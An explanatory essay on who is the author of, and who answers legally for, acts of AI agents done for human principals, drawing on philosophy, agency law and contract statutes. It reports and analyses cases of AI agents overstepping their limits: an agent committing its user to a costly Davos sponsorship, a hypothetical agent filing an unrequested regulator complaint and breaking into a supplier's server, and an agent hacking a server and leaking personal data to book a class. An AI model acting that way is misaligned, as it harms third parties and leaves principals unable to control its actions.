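# Who counts as the author of actions taken by AI agents for human principals

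## What does it mean to be the author of something an AI agent did?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that works towards a goal somebody gives it. It chooses its own steps and uses tools, accounts or money that somebody has let it access. People and firms use AI agents to write code, buy goods, answer customers and send messages. The agent's decisions usually reach others under the name of the person or firm using it. For example, a supplier that receives an order from a firm may never learn that software picked the supplier.

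Attribution means treating an act as a given party's act, whether in law, in a computer record or in ordinary judgement. Attributing an AI agent's act to the person or firm behind it is often right, but sometimes it hides a choice that no person made. Telling these cases apart requires an account of what makes anybody the author of an act. Philosophers have given two different answers, one based on permission and the other on deliberation.

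The principal is the person or organisation the AI agent acts for. The deployer sets the AI agent running and gives it access, and is often also the principal. The developer trained the model or built the agent software. A legal agent is a person who acts for another with the other's assent and under the other's control, which is what lawyers have long meant by "agent".

### How an AI agent runs

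An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can write a travel itinerary but cannot book one. As Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*, a person then has to read the output and act on it. Tools remove that need. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A program around the model supplies a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request for one of them, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses another step, and this repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

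Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes the loop step by step. The user gives an instruction. The agent breaks it into subgoals, picks a tool, runs it, evaluates the result, and may revise the subgoals before picking the next tool. If the instruction is to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without further input from the user. Many of these steps require somebody's credentials (a password, an access token, a saved card) to use the service. The airline receives the traveller's name and card number but no information about the fares the agent rejected.

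The agent has to choose because instructions leave things out. In both law and computer science, Riedl and Desai write, nobody can list in advance every acceptable way of doing a task or every limit on it. Someone who asks an assistant to send a document overnight may not name the courier, so a sensible assistant picks one. AI agents fill such gaps too, though not always well. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

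On a long task, the person who gave the instruction will probably see the beginning and the result, but few of the steps between. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new ones, however, so many of them were presumably still watching. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In a sample of business and developer traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, although Claude did the classifying, and "in some way" need not mean that anybody looked at the particular call. New sessions on several plans have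 since stopped asking the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made the change after finding that users approved 97% of these prompts.

### Authorship by permission

Thomas Hobbes defines authorship by permission in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He starts from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant a mask, and extends the idea to courts and business. An actor is anyone who speaks or acts for somebody else, and the author is the one who "owneth his words and actions". Just as an owner has dominion over goods, an author has authority, which is a right to do an act, and can lend that right to an actor by commission or licence. Under this definition, who thought of the act or weighed it up doesn't affect who its author is.

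An agreement the actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as if the author had made it in person. If an actor who has already promised obedience does something wrong at the author's command, the wrong is the author's. People who grant authority "without stint" own everything their representative does, including things they never thought of.

But a principal owns an actor's actions only within the limits of the commission. He is not the author of an agreement made "against or beside the authority he gave", so a person who deals with an actor without knowing the commission does so at his own risk. If the actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone, "there being no author but himself".

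That last rule assumes an actor who can take the act upon himself, which an AI agent may not be able to do. Hobbes allows that a rector can act for a church and an overseer for a bridge, but holds that inanimate things "cannot be authors" and cannot give anybody authority. He was writing about things that people represent, whereas an AI agent does the representing, so his text does not settle its case. Still, if software counts as an inanimate thing in his sense, an act it performs outside its commission has no author, because the principal never owned the act and the software cannot own it.

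### Authorship by deliberation

On the rival view, the author of an act is whoever did the thinking that produced it. The best-known modern source of this view is the American philosopher Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out his account, in which explaining an action means identifying a desire for some end and a belief that the act would serve it, which together caused the act. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a cream soda and know that the barber sells them, but the soda doesn't explain the trip if it was the wish for a haircut that moved him.

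Davidson adds that an action is intentional only under a description. If somebody flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, they have performed one action. It is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, but unintentional when described as alerting the burglar.

Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher from whom Davidson took the point about descriptions, held that intentional actions are those to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies, one that asks for the agent's reasons. She also held that people know what they are doing, and what for, through what she called "knowledge without observation", according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Delegators do badly on this test. A manager who opens a log in the morning to find out what the software did overnight knows it only by observation,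 and did not act on the reasons recorded there.

The manager may not be the author of everything the instruction caused, as an example from Davidson suggests. A man shoots at an enemy and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, yet he did not kill intentionally. One common repair to the theory is to require that the outcome follow the person's plan. An instruction that sets off steps nobody planned is somewhat similar, but the pigs were not running to serve the gunman's purpose, whereas an AI agent mostly picks its steps to serve the user's.

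A harder problem is that Davidson's account requires beliefs and desires, and whether a language model has any is an open question. If it has none, then on the deliberation view the act has no author. For most purposes, it is enough to ask whose choice determined that this act would happen rather than another. That party is the originator. When software compares six suppliers and picks one, the choice happens in the software, whether or not it has desires. Yao similarly recommends that courts work from the log of the interaction and set aside both the user's private intentions and the inner workings of the neural network.

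### Acting through a proxy

Permission and deliberation can suggest different authors for the same act, because one party may give permission while another deliberates. Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) studies cases in which one party's act counts as another's, as when a spokesperson reads out a statement and the company thereby makes an announcement. For this to happen, the company must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must know about the arrangement and recognise that the spokesperson is acting in that role.

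Proxies with discretion are the interesting case. Suppose Ludwig gives someone a power of attorney to invest his money as she judges best. When she buys shares in his name, he counts as having bought them. He is intentionally handling his investments through her, but she is the one who intentionally buys those particular shares. Davidson's point about descriptions explains how both can hold, since the act is intentionally his under the general description "handling the investments" but not under the specific description "buying those shares".

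Ludwig also distinguishes acts done in a person's name from acts that are the person's own, which is an important distinction for AI agents. A court-appointed guardian may sell a child's property in the child's name, but the sale is not the child's act. The guardian is not the child's proxy, because the child authorised nothing.

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig and reaches a rule close to Hobbes's: whoever authorised a proxy's act is its author, unless the proxy exceeded the power granted, in which case the proxy is the author. He also holds that a proxy must be capable of intention and must accept the role, which is why a dog cannot be its owner's proxy. An AI agent may well fail that test. If so, a firm does not, strictly, act through its software as it acts through a spokesperson. Even so, someone gave the software permission to do certain things and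 not others, and we can ask whether a given act fell within those limits without deciding what kind of being the software is.

### Four questions in place of one

"Who did it?" therefore runs together at least four questions:

- Who originated the act, in the sense that their own choice settled that it would happen rather than another?
- Who authorised it?
- Who executed it, that is, carried it out?
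- Who answers for it, by explaining it, paying for the damage or taking the blame?

When a person acts alone and on her own account, all four questions usually have the same answer. When she delegates, the answers differ, and not always in the same way. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The software originated the citations, but the lawyers executed the filing and answered for it.

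People could also be answerable for acts they didn't author long before AI. Garcia-Godinez contrasts the author of an act with somebody who merely owns its consequences, such as a dog's owner who pays for the damage it does or an employer who pays for an employee's negligence. Hobbes also discussed the surety, who promises to perform if somebody else fails to, though he counted the surety as a conditional author.

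Origination can be partial, because one party may choose the goal and another the means. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) distinguishes three levels of AI agency for its experiments on how people assign causes and blame. At the low level, a human sets both the goal and the means, and the AI system carries them out. At the medium level, the human sets only the goal. At the high level, the AI system sets both.

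These levels fit single steps better than whole jobs. Yao makes the same point about his own categories, noting that one run of an AI agent can pass through several. He describes the medium level as the human controlling the "what" and the agent controlling the "how". To decide whether a step is a means to the user's goal or a new goal, he asks whether a recorded chain of subgoals and tool calls connects the user's instruction to that step in ordinary means-end terms.

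An agent's step can pass that test even if the agent had no authority to take it. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported on Sebastian Heyneman, who had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classes the sponsorship as a means to Heyneman's own goal, although Heyneman never approved it.

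### The packaging example

A purchasing manager tells an AI agent to cut the firm's packaging costs by 10%. The agent can read the supplier files, send email from the firm's account and sign supply contracts. It compares offers and signs with a new supplier, which is within its task. It also finds mismatched figures for recycled content in the old supplier's papers and, though nobody asked it to, sends a regulator a complaint about that supplier in the firm's name.

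| | Contract with the new supplier | Complaint about the old supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Who originated it? | The manager chose the saving; the AI agent chose the supplier and the terms | The AI agent |
| Who authorised it? | The manager, for the firm | Nobody |
| Who executed it? | The AI agent, with the firm's credentials | The AI agent, with the firm's credentials |
| Who answers for it? | The firm | Unsettled, though the regulator will turn first to the firm |

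The contract is a medium-level act, like Ludwig's investments. The manager meant to get cheaper packaging but did not specifically intend to use this supplier. "The firm signed with the new supplier" is still true, because the choice fell within what the manager had delegated. The firm gave authority to the manager, who passed it to the AI agent, and neither could pass on more than they had. On Garcia-Godinez's account, nobody can authorise a proxy to do what they could not rightfully do themselves, so if the manager may not sign contracts above a certain value, neither may the AI agent.

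The firm is not the author of the complaint under either the permission test or the deliberation test. It did not authorise the letter, and nobody who works there considered sending one. Yet the regulator has a letter sent in the firm's name from the firm's own account, much as the guardian's sale was made in the child's name. It is harder to say who is responsible for the letter. Under Garcia-Godinez's rule for a proxy that exceeds its authority, both authorship and the duty to compensate would pass to the AI agent, which has no money. Riedl and Desai note that the financial and criminal penalties that restrain human agents do not apply to software. The firm may still be liable on a ground other than having authorised the complaint, since Garcia-Godinez allows that a principal may be liable for failing to supervise a proxy whose act was not the principal's own. Courts assess legal authority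 by their own rules and may reach a different result.

The complaint is a high-level act, because recycled content has nothing to do with the 10% target. If the agent had instead complained to get the firm out of the old contract without a termination fee, the complaint would have been a means to the manager's own goal, as the Davos sponsorship was to Heyneman's. The manager would then have more to explain, though the complaint would still be one that nobody at the firm had chosen or allowed.

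Suppose instead that the instruction had been to cut costs by 10% by any means necessary. Whether the firm is the author would then depend on whether authorship requires permission or deliberation. On Hobbes's view, permission that broad plausibly makes the firm the author of a complaint sent to avoid the fee, even though the idea never occurred to the manager. On the deliberation view, the choice is still the software's, however broad the permission. Even that instruction would not cover the complaint about recycled content.

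## When does the law treat an AI agent's act as its principal's act?

Agency law determines when one person's act changes another person's legal position. Judges in the United States made most of it, case by case. Lawyers look it up in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Restatement is not a statute, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative, according to *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, who doubt whether its rules suit AI agents at all.

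Under § 1.01, an agency relationship requires both the principal's assent and the legal agent's agreement to act for her and under her control. The relationship is fiduciary, so he must put her interests ahead of his own. Her control need not be complete. The drafters remark in a comment that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

When a legal agent has authority and tells a third party whom he represents, the resulting contract is between the principal and the third party, and the agent is normally not a party to it. His authority may be actual or apparent, and the principal can also supply it afterwards by ratifying the contract.

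### Actual authority

A legal agent has actual authority to do something if, when he does it, he reasonably believes that the principal wants it done, based on what she has said or done towards him (§ 2.02). This authority also covers steps necessary or incidental to her objectives; lawyers often call this implied authority. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), for example, a federal court in Texas held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

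Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add prices to the courier example. The boss says only that the document is urgent and must arrive by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. They conclude that the assistant probably had authority, because the boss stressed the urgency and gave no instructions about price. In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai add a $100 spending limit. An assistant who then spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

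An instruction to an AI agent can leave much more open. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, without naming the platform, the customers or the acceptable ways of marketing to them. A human agent would have to reasonably infer what the principal wanted, and would sometimes have to ask. A principal who grants wide discretion is bound by reasonable uses of it, even if she comes to regret granting it.

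### Apparent authority and ratification

Under apparent authority, an act binds the principal if a third party reasonably believes that the actor may act for her and that belief traces back to something she said or did. This holds even if she had privately forbidden the act (§ 2.03). Australian lawyers use the term ostensible authority, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives much the same test.

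Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, give the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign for new products. Her word alone would not normally bind the bar. The bar must also have done something, such as making her the manager or paying for her earlier orders. Similarly, an AI agent's claim to be authorised proves little, but if a firm gives the software a purchasing account, a supplier can rely on that. Stern and Greenwood suggest that apparent authority may be particularly relevant to AI agents, because third parties see what the software does but not its instructions.

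A principal who learns of an unauthorised act can ratify it by accepting it, in words or by conduct such as keeping the goods, and the law then treats the act as authorised from the start (§ 4.01). She cannot accept only the favourable parts of a deal. She must also know the material facts, which is a harder condition to meet when people approve an AI agent's steps without reading them.

A contract made without authority does not bind the principal unless the principal ratifies it. If it does not, the third party can claim against the legal agent, because anyone who makes a contract in another's name implicitly promises that he has the power to do so (§ 6.10). This is close to Hobbes's rule that an agreement made on a false claim of authority binds only the actor.

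### Why software is not a legal agent

None of this literally applies to an AI agent, because a legal agent is a person who consents. In a comment to § 1.04, the Restatement's drafters wrote that computer programs cannot be principals or agents and are, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, gives some reasons: software cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence.

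It also doesn't help to call the AI agent a subagent, meaning someone a legal agent appoints to help with the job. A subagent is personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. But an AI agent has no assets to pay damages with, and the developer's instructions override the user's.

The drafters' comment has rather weak support. Kolt notes that they cited only one article, from 2000, and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. Kolt also notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule. Some scholars argue that a firm using a computer as it would use an employee should get the same legal treatment, while others reply that nobody would recognise the result as agency. Kolt also mentions a middle position, that the case for applying agency doctrine gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

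The company that runs the software may be a legal agent even though the software cannot be. Stern and Greenwood consider a firm that offers customers an AI shopping assistant. A customer could argue in court that the firm was acting as her agent, and the court would probably look at how she had configured the assistant and what terms she had accepted. If the court agreed with her, the firm would owe her fiduciary duties.

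A court could still apply agency rules to an AI agent by analogy. Apparent authority and ratification would be fairly easy to apply, since they depend mostly on what the principal and the third party did. Actual authority is harder because it depends on what the agent believed, but a court could ask instead how a reasonable agent would have understood the instructions. The greater problem arises when the AI agent acts without authority. The third party can sue a human agent who exceeded his authority but cannot sue software, so if the principal is not liable, the third party bears the loss.

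If an AI agent is treated as an instrument, its messages are the user's own, as if she had sent them by fax, and she cannot argue that it exceeded its authority. The analogy with human agents allows that defense, so it can leave people who deal with AI agents worse off. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects to the analogy partly for this reason. In his view, agency law stops being useful just where AI systems become hardest to control, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority.

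### How contract law manages without a legal agent

American legislatures dealt with contracts made by software long before large language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, covers the "electronic agent", a program used to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing what it does. The name is misleading, since the drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

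Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The contract therefore does not fail merely because no human mind was present when it was made. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a human being.

Another section of UETA determines whose deal it is by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. That rule alone would be circular, but the drafters' comments explain that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and they left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

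The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 settles less, because it does not specify when a program's action is attributable to its user. Its provision on electronic agents bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because such a program helped to form it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". To decide whether it is, courts must turn to state law, where the ordinary rules of contract usually give the answer. Under those rules, a message counts as the user's assent if a reasonable person on the other side would have taken it that way, even if the user privately thought otherwise.

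The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024, and the General Assembly passed a resolution on it that December. The model law was meant to cover contracts made with AI techniques as well as dealings between machines (UN Information Service, 2024).

UNCITRAL's Article 7 attributes an action by whatever procedure the parties to a contract have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person "who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody may deny attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". The article leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules, so a party may accept that an order was its own and still argue, for instance, that the seller had deceived it.

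Broadly, Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A buyer whose software orders 10,000 chairs instead of 10 therefore has some protection against a seller who noticed the mistake, but much less against a seller who had no reason to suspect one.

The words "for that purpose" could cause trouble with AI agents. If a firm runs an agent to buy packaging and it does something unconnected with buying, it isn't clear that the firm was using it for the purpose in question. This is part of the larger problem of acts that nobody requested. A model law also binds nobody until a country enacts it. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, from a joint project with UNCITRAL, is meant to give businesses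 terms they can put into their own contracts in the meantime.

### A chatbot's discount and a trading program's price

Courts have had to decide similar questions without guidance from these texts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, and Air Canada refused to pay.

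The airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives" (Desai and Riedl also report this defence). The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

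Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because a company is generally liable when a help-desk employee carelessly gives a customer wrong information as part of the job. However, the decision has limited significance. It comes from a small-claims body whose rulings do not bind other courts, it rests on negligent misrepresentation rather than contract or agency, and the tribunal had no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

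*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, involved much larger sums and a harder question. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut its system off from outside prices, leaving few orders on the exchange. The platform then began automatically closing out the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed funds. It bought ether for them from B2C2's program at 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data.

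Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's defence relied partly on the law of mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. But programs had made these contracts, and no human at B2C2 had been watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price to exploit somebody's error, so the defence failed and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let the cancellation stand.

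The majority's approach depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The programmer had written the rule that fixed the price, so it made sense to examine his state of mind. When a language model proposes a price, nobody has written such a rule. The developer's engineers know nothing about the deal, and the user may know little about it.

Agency law generally imputes to the principal what a human agent knows, if it is material to the agent's duties (§ 5.03). To apply this rule by analogy, a court would have to decide what an AI agent "knows", which Kolt describes as an open scientific question. Mance's approach seems easier to use, since it requires no finding about what went on inside the software.

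### Is the comparison with human agents worth making?

Few scholars want courts to apply agency law directly to AI agents, but scholars disagree about how much can be learned from it. Desai and Riedl use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They reject applying it directly because software cannot consent and is not deterred by the penalties that agency law relies on to make agents tell third parties whom they represent.

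Desai and Riedl would rely on engineering instead. A shop can use its application programming interface (API), the set of requests its software accepts from other programs, to control what an AI agent may do there. An AI agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 a pint can do so only if the shop's system accepts the order. The shop can also require proof of who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends, which Desai and Riedl think could be more reliable than trusting a human agent to be honest.

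Kolt finds agency law helpful for describing what can go wrong with AI agents. An AI agent may have information its user lacks, misread its instructions, serve somebody else's interests or pass work on to other agents. The usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and penalties) may not work on AI agents, so Kolt proposes new principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Liability would fall on those best able to prevent the harm and to pay for it.

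Desai and Riedl answer that the established practices of online commerce will probably handle contracts and liability better than broad principles of that kind. Their argument is persuasive for shops that build an interface for AI agents, but some agents don't need one. OpenAI's Operator, which Kolt describes, used a web browser much as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. A shop that receives such an order can check the card, but it can't tell that the cardholder never wanted the eggs.

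Cheong and colleagues see less value in the comparison. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model trainer, a hosting company, an application developer and a user all shape what an AI agent does. They also argue that AI agents fail at the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite a study by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and another in which AI agents handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner described the request as urgent.

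These failures matter a great deal to the user, but they bear less on whether a contract binds her. A buyer who takes bribes is disloyal to his employer, but the employer is still normally bound to a seller who didn't know about the bribes. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself describes protecting third parties as a major and often overlooked goal of agency law. Cheong and colleagues are more convincing about remedies. The employer can recover the bribe from the buyer, whereas the user of an AI agent often has no contract with most of the companies that shaped its behaviour.

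Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, focuses on the developers among those companies. She argues that they are "shadow principals", with persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, influence over an AI agent that is supposed to act for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the phrase a few months earlier for developers, platforms and advertisers. An example from Riedl and Desai illustrates such influence. A user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $450 and $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the software has a deal with that seller. The user never learns about the lower price.

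Influence arguably does not make anybody a principal, because the Restatement defines a principal as the person on whose behalf the legal agent acts, and the purchase was still made for the user. A company that secretly steers the purchase looks more like a disloyal agent. If a court accepted Stern and Greenwood's suggestion that the company can be the user's legal agent, existing law would forbid the deal.

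But that depends on the company owing the user a duty, and *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to narrow users' remedies. Lee doesn't want to abandon agency law either. She proposes adapting its tools to deal with developers, which seems right for disputes between users and developers. The seller who charged $450 in good faith can enforce the sale in any case.

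### The supplier contract

The AI agent's contract with the new packaging supplier is an easy case under all of these rules. Under UETA, it does not matter that nobody read the terms. By analogy with actual authority, the agent could choose a supplier because that was necessary to make the saving the manager had asked for, and she had expressly allowed it to sign. Under article 7, the contract is the firm's because the firm used the system to make contracts.

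Now suppose the manager had told the AI agent to sign nothing above $50,000, and it signed for $80,000. A human buyer who did this would have lacked actual authority. But the supplier received a signed contract from the firm's purchasing account and didn't know about the limit. The firm would probably be bound through apparent authority, and it would certainly struggle to avoid the contract if the court treated the software as its tool.

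If the firm had written to suppliers that a director must sign anything above $50,000, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the AI agent had authority, or taken the email as the firm's assent under ordinary contract law. The agency analogy and the tool view lead to the same result here, as they often will, because both protect only reasonable reliance. The firm could still ratify by using the boxes once it knew what had happened. If it refused, the supplier would have no human buyer to sue for exceeding his authority.

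In a third variation, the supplier means to quote $900 per thousand boxes but types $90, and the AI agent accepts within seconds. An experienced human buyer would have noticed the error, and the supplier could then probably have escaped the contract. If the court looks only at what people at the firm knew, the firm keeps its bargain because nobody there noticed. On Mance's test in *Quoine*, the firm loses the bargain because a reasonable buyer would have seen the error.

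The supplier in the packaging contract may not know that it dealt with software. It knows the firm is the principal and must pay, so it has little reason under contract law to ask whether an AI agent was involved. Agency law's rules on undisclosed principals cover the reverse case, in which the third party knows the agent but not the principal, and the agent also becomes a party to the contract.

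A court would also not have to find out who chose the supplier. UNCITRAL acknowledged in a working paper on the Model Law that it may be difficult to trace an autonomous system's output to the will of a particular party, and article 7 attributes the action without requiring this. The firm would owe the supplier the same money whether the manager picked the supplier herself, the AI agent picked it from six offers, or the developer had a deal that tipped the choice.

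## Who answers in law when the agent did something nobody asked for?

The AI agent's letter complaining about the old packaging supplier is not a contract, so the rules that bind the firm to the new supplier don't settle who answers for it. Nobody at the firm authorised the letter or decided to send it, and nobody has ratified it since. Suppose the figures didn't match only because the old supplier had changed how it measured recycled content halfway through the year, but the regulator opened an investigation and a large customer suspended its orders. The supplier has lost money because of the letter and wants compensation.

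Someone harmed by an AI agent cannot sue the software, so they need a person or company to sue and a legal ground for doing so. They might argue that the firm using the agent was careless, or that it must pay for the agent's wrongs as it would for an employee's. The law is hardest to apply to an AI agent when it also requires that somebody meant to do the act or knew certain facts, as some claims and most serious crimes do.

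### Carelessness

Legal experts cited by The Indian Express in August 2026 expected most civil suits over AI agents to rest on negligence. As Keith (2026) explains in *Panel*, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises.

The old supplier may have trouble showing that the firm owed it a duty of care. Courts readily find a duty to avoid injuring people or damaging property, but are more cautious about purely financial losses. If there was a duty, the breach would lie in how the firm set up the AI agent. The agent needed to read supplier files and sign contracts, but not to write to regulators. The firm could have required a person to approve any message to outsiders other than suppliers.

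The firm will probably reply that it could not have foreseen the letter. However, a defendant only has to have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives the example of a bank that can predict that its trading agent might lose money without predicting the glitch that causes the loss.

The same column, by an executive at Singapore's government technology agency, describes a harder case. It comes from a May 2026 discussion paper by a working group of lawyers and technologists convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. A user tells a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information while doing so. The agent writes in its reasoning log that this is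 a serious step and that it would normally check with her first, but that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

Every element of negligence is difficult to prove here. The company that built the model has never heard of the cloud provider whose server the agent attacked, so it may not have owed that provider a duty. Even on a generous view of foreseeability, a cyberattack is hard to call a foreseeable result of a request to book a class. The cause might be the user's instruction, a gap in the deployer's safety rules or something in the model's training. To find out, a claimant may need logs, training data and proprietary code.

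The packaging complaint is easier to foresee, because a firm that lets an AI agent read its suppliers' files and send email from its account can foresee that the agent may send somebody a damaging email. What a deployer can foresee seems to depend at least as much on the access it gives the agent as on the task it sets. The woman who wanted a place in a class had not given her agent access to anybody's server, so she has a better defence than the firm.

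Harmful acts that nobody requested become more foreseeable as AI agents commit more of them, which makes it harder for a deployer to claim surprise. Some scholars already argue that such failures are foreseeable as a class, even if particular ones are not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't show how to divide fault between a user and a developer when neither could foresee the particular act.

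### When an employee acts for his own ends

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was not careless. This liability does not cover what lawyers call a frolic. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* places an act outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer (§ 7.07).

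If a human purchasing clerk had sent the complaint because he thought the firm would want a supplier's false claims exposed, the firm would probably be liable for any wrong he did in sending it. If he had sent it out of a personal grudge, the firm would probably not be liable, but the supplier could sue the clerk. The firm's liability depends on the clerk's purpose, and it is hard to say what would count as an AI agent's private purpose.

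*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, argues that a company can't escape liability by claiming its AI agent was on a frolic of its own, because the software is legally just the company's tool. This argument is strong in contract but weaker for accidental harm. The owner of a machine that malfunctions is usually liable only if he was careless, so calling the AI agent a tool also removes the basis for holding the company liable without fault, as an employer is for an employee.

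Yao takes nearly the opposite view. He calls it autonomous drift when an AI agent changes its own subgoals or makes unvetted tool calls without confirming them with the user. He compares drift to an employee's frolic, which suggests that the firm would not be liable as an employer for the complaint. He also links drift to strict product liability, under which a maker or seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. The old supplier might then sue the developer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed without deciding whether they were right.

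### Why intent is the hard case

A court can judge whether a firm was careless by comparing what it did with what a careful firm would have done. But intent and knowledge depend on what was in somebody's mind, and when an AI agent acts unprompted, there may be no mind to examine.

This can matter even in a civil case. The old supplier's most obvious claim is that the letter defamed it. Many American states protect reports to public authorities from defamation suits, but some of them withdraw that protection if whoever made the report knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Suppose the supplier's files contained an email explaining the change of method, and the AI agent had opened it before writing to the regulator, though nobody at the firm had. A clerk who had read the email would have known the complaint was unfounded, but a court would again have to decide what, if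 anything, an AI agent "knows".

Courts can attribute an employee's intent to a company, much as they attribute knowledge, but only if some employee had that intent. According to a note by the law firm Shumaker, statutes that depend on what a person "knows" or "intends" may force courts to decide whose state of mind to attach to an AI agent's actions.

Hacking law shows the difficulty most clearly. In a variant of the example, the AI agent got the recycled-content figures by logging in to the old supplier's server with a password it had found in an email. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A victim who loses at least $5,000 can also sue under it. The firm's software accessed the server, but nobody at the firm intended it to or knew that it had.

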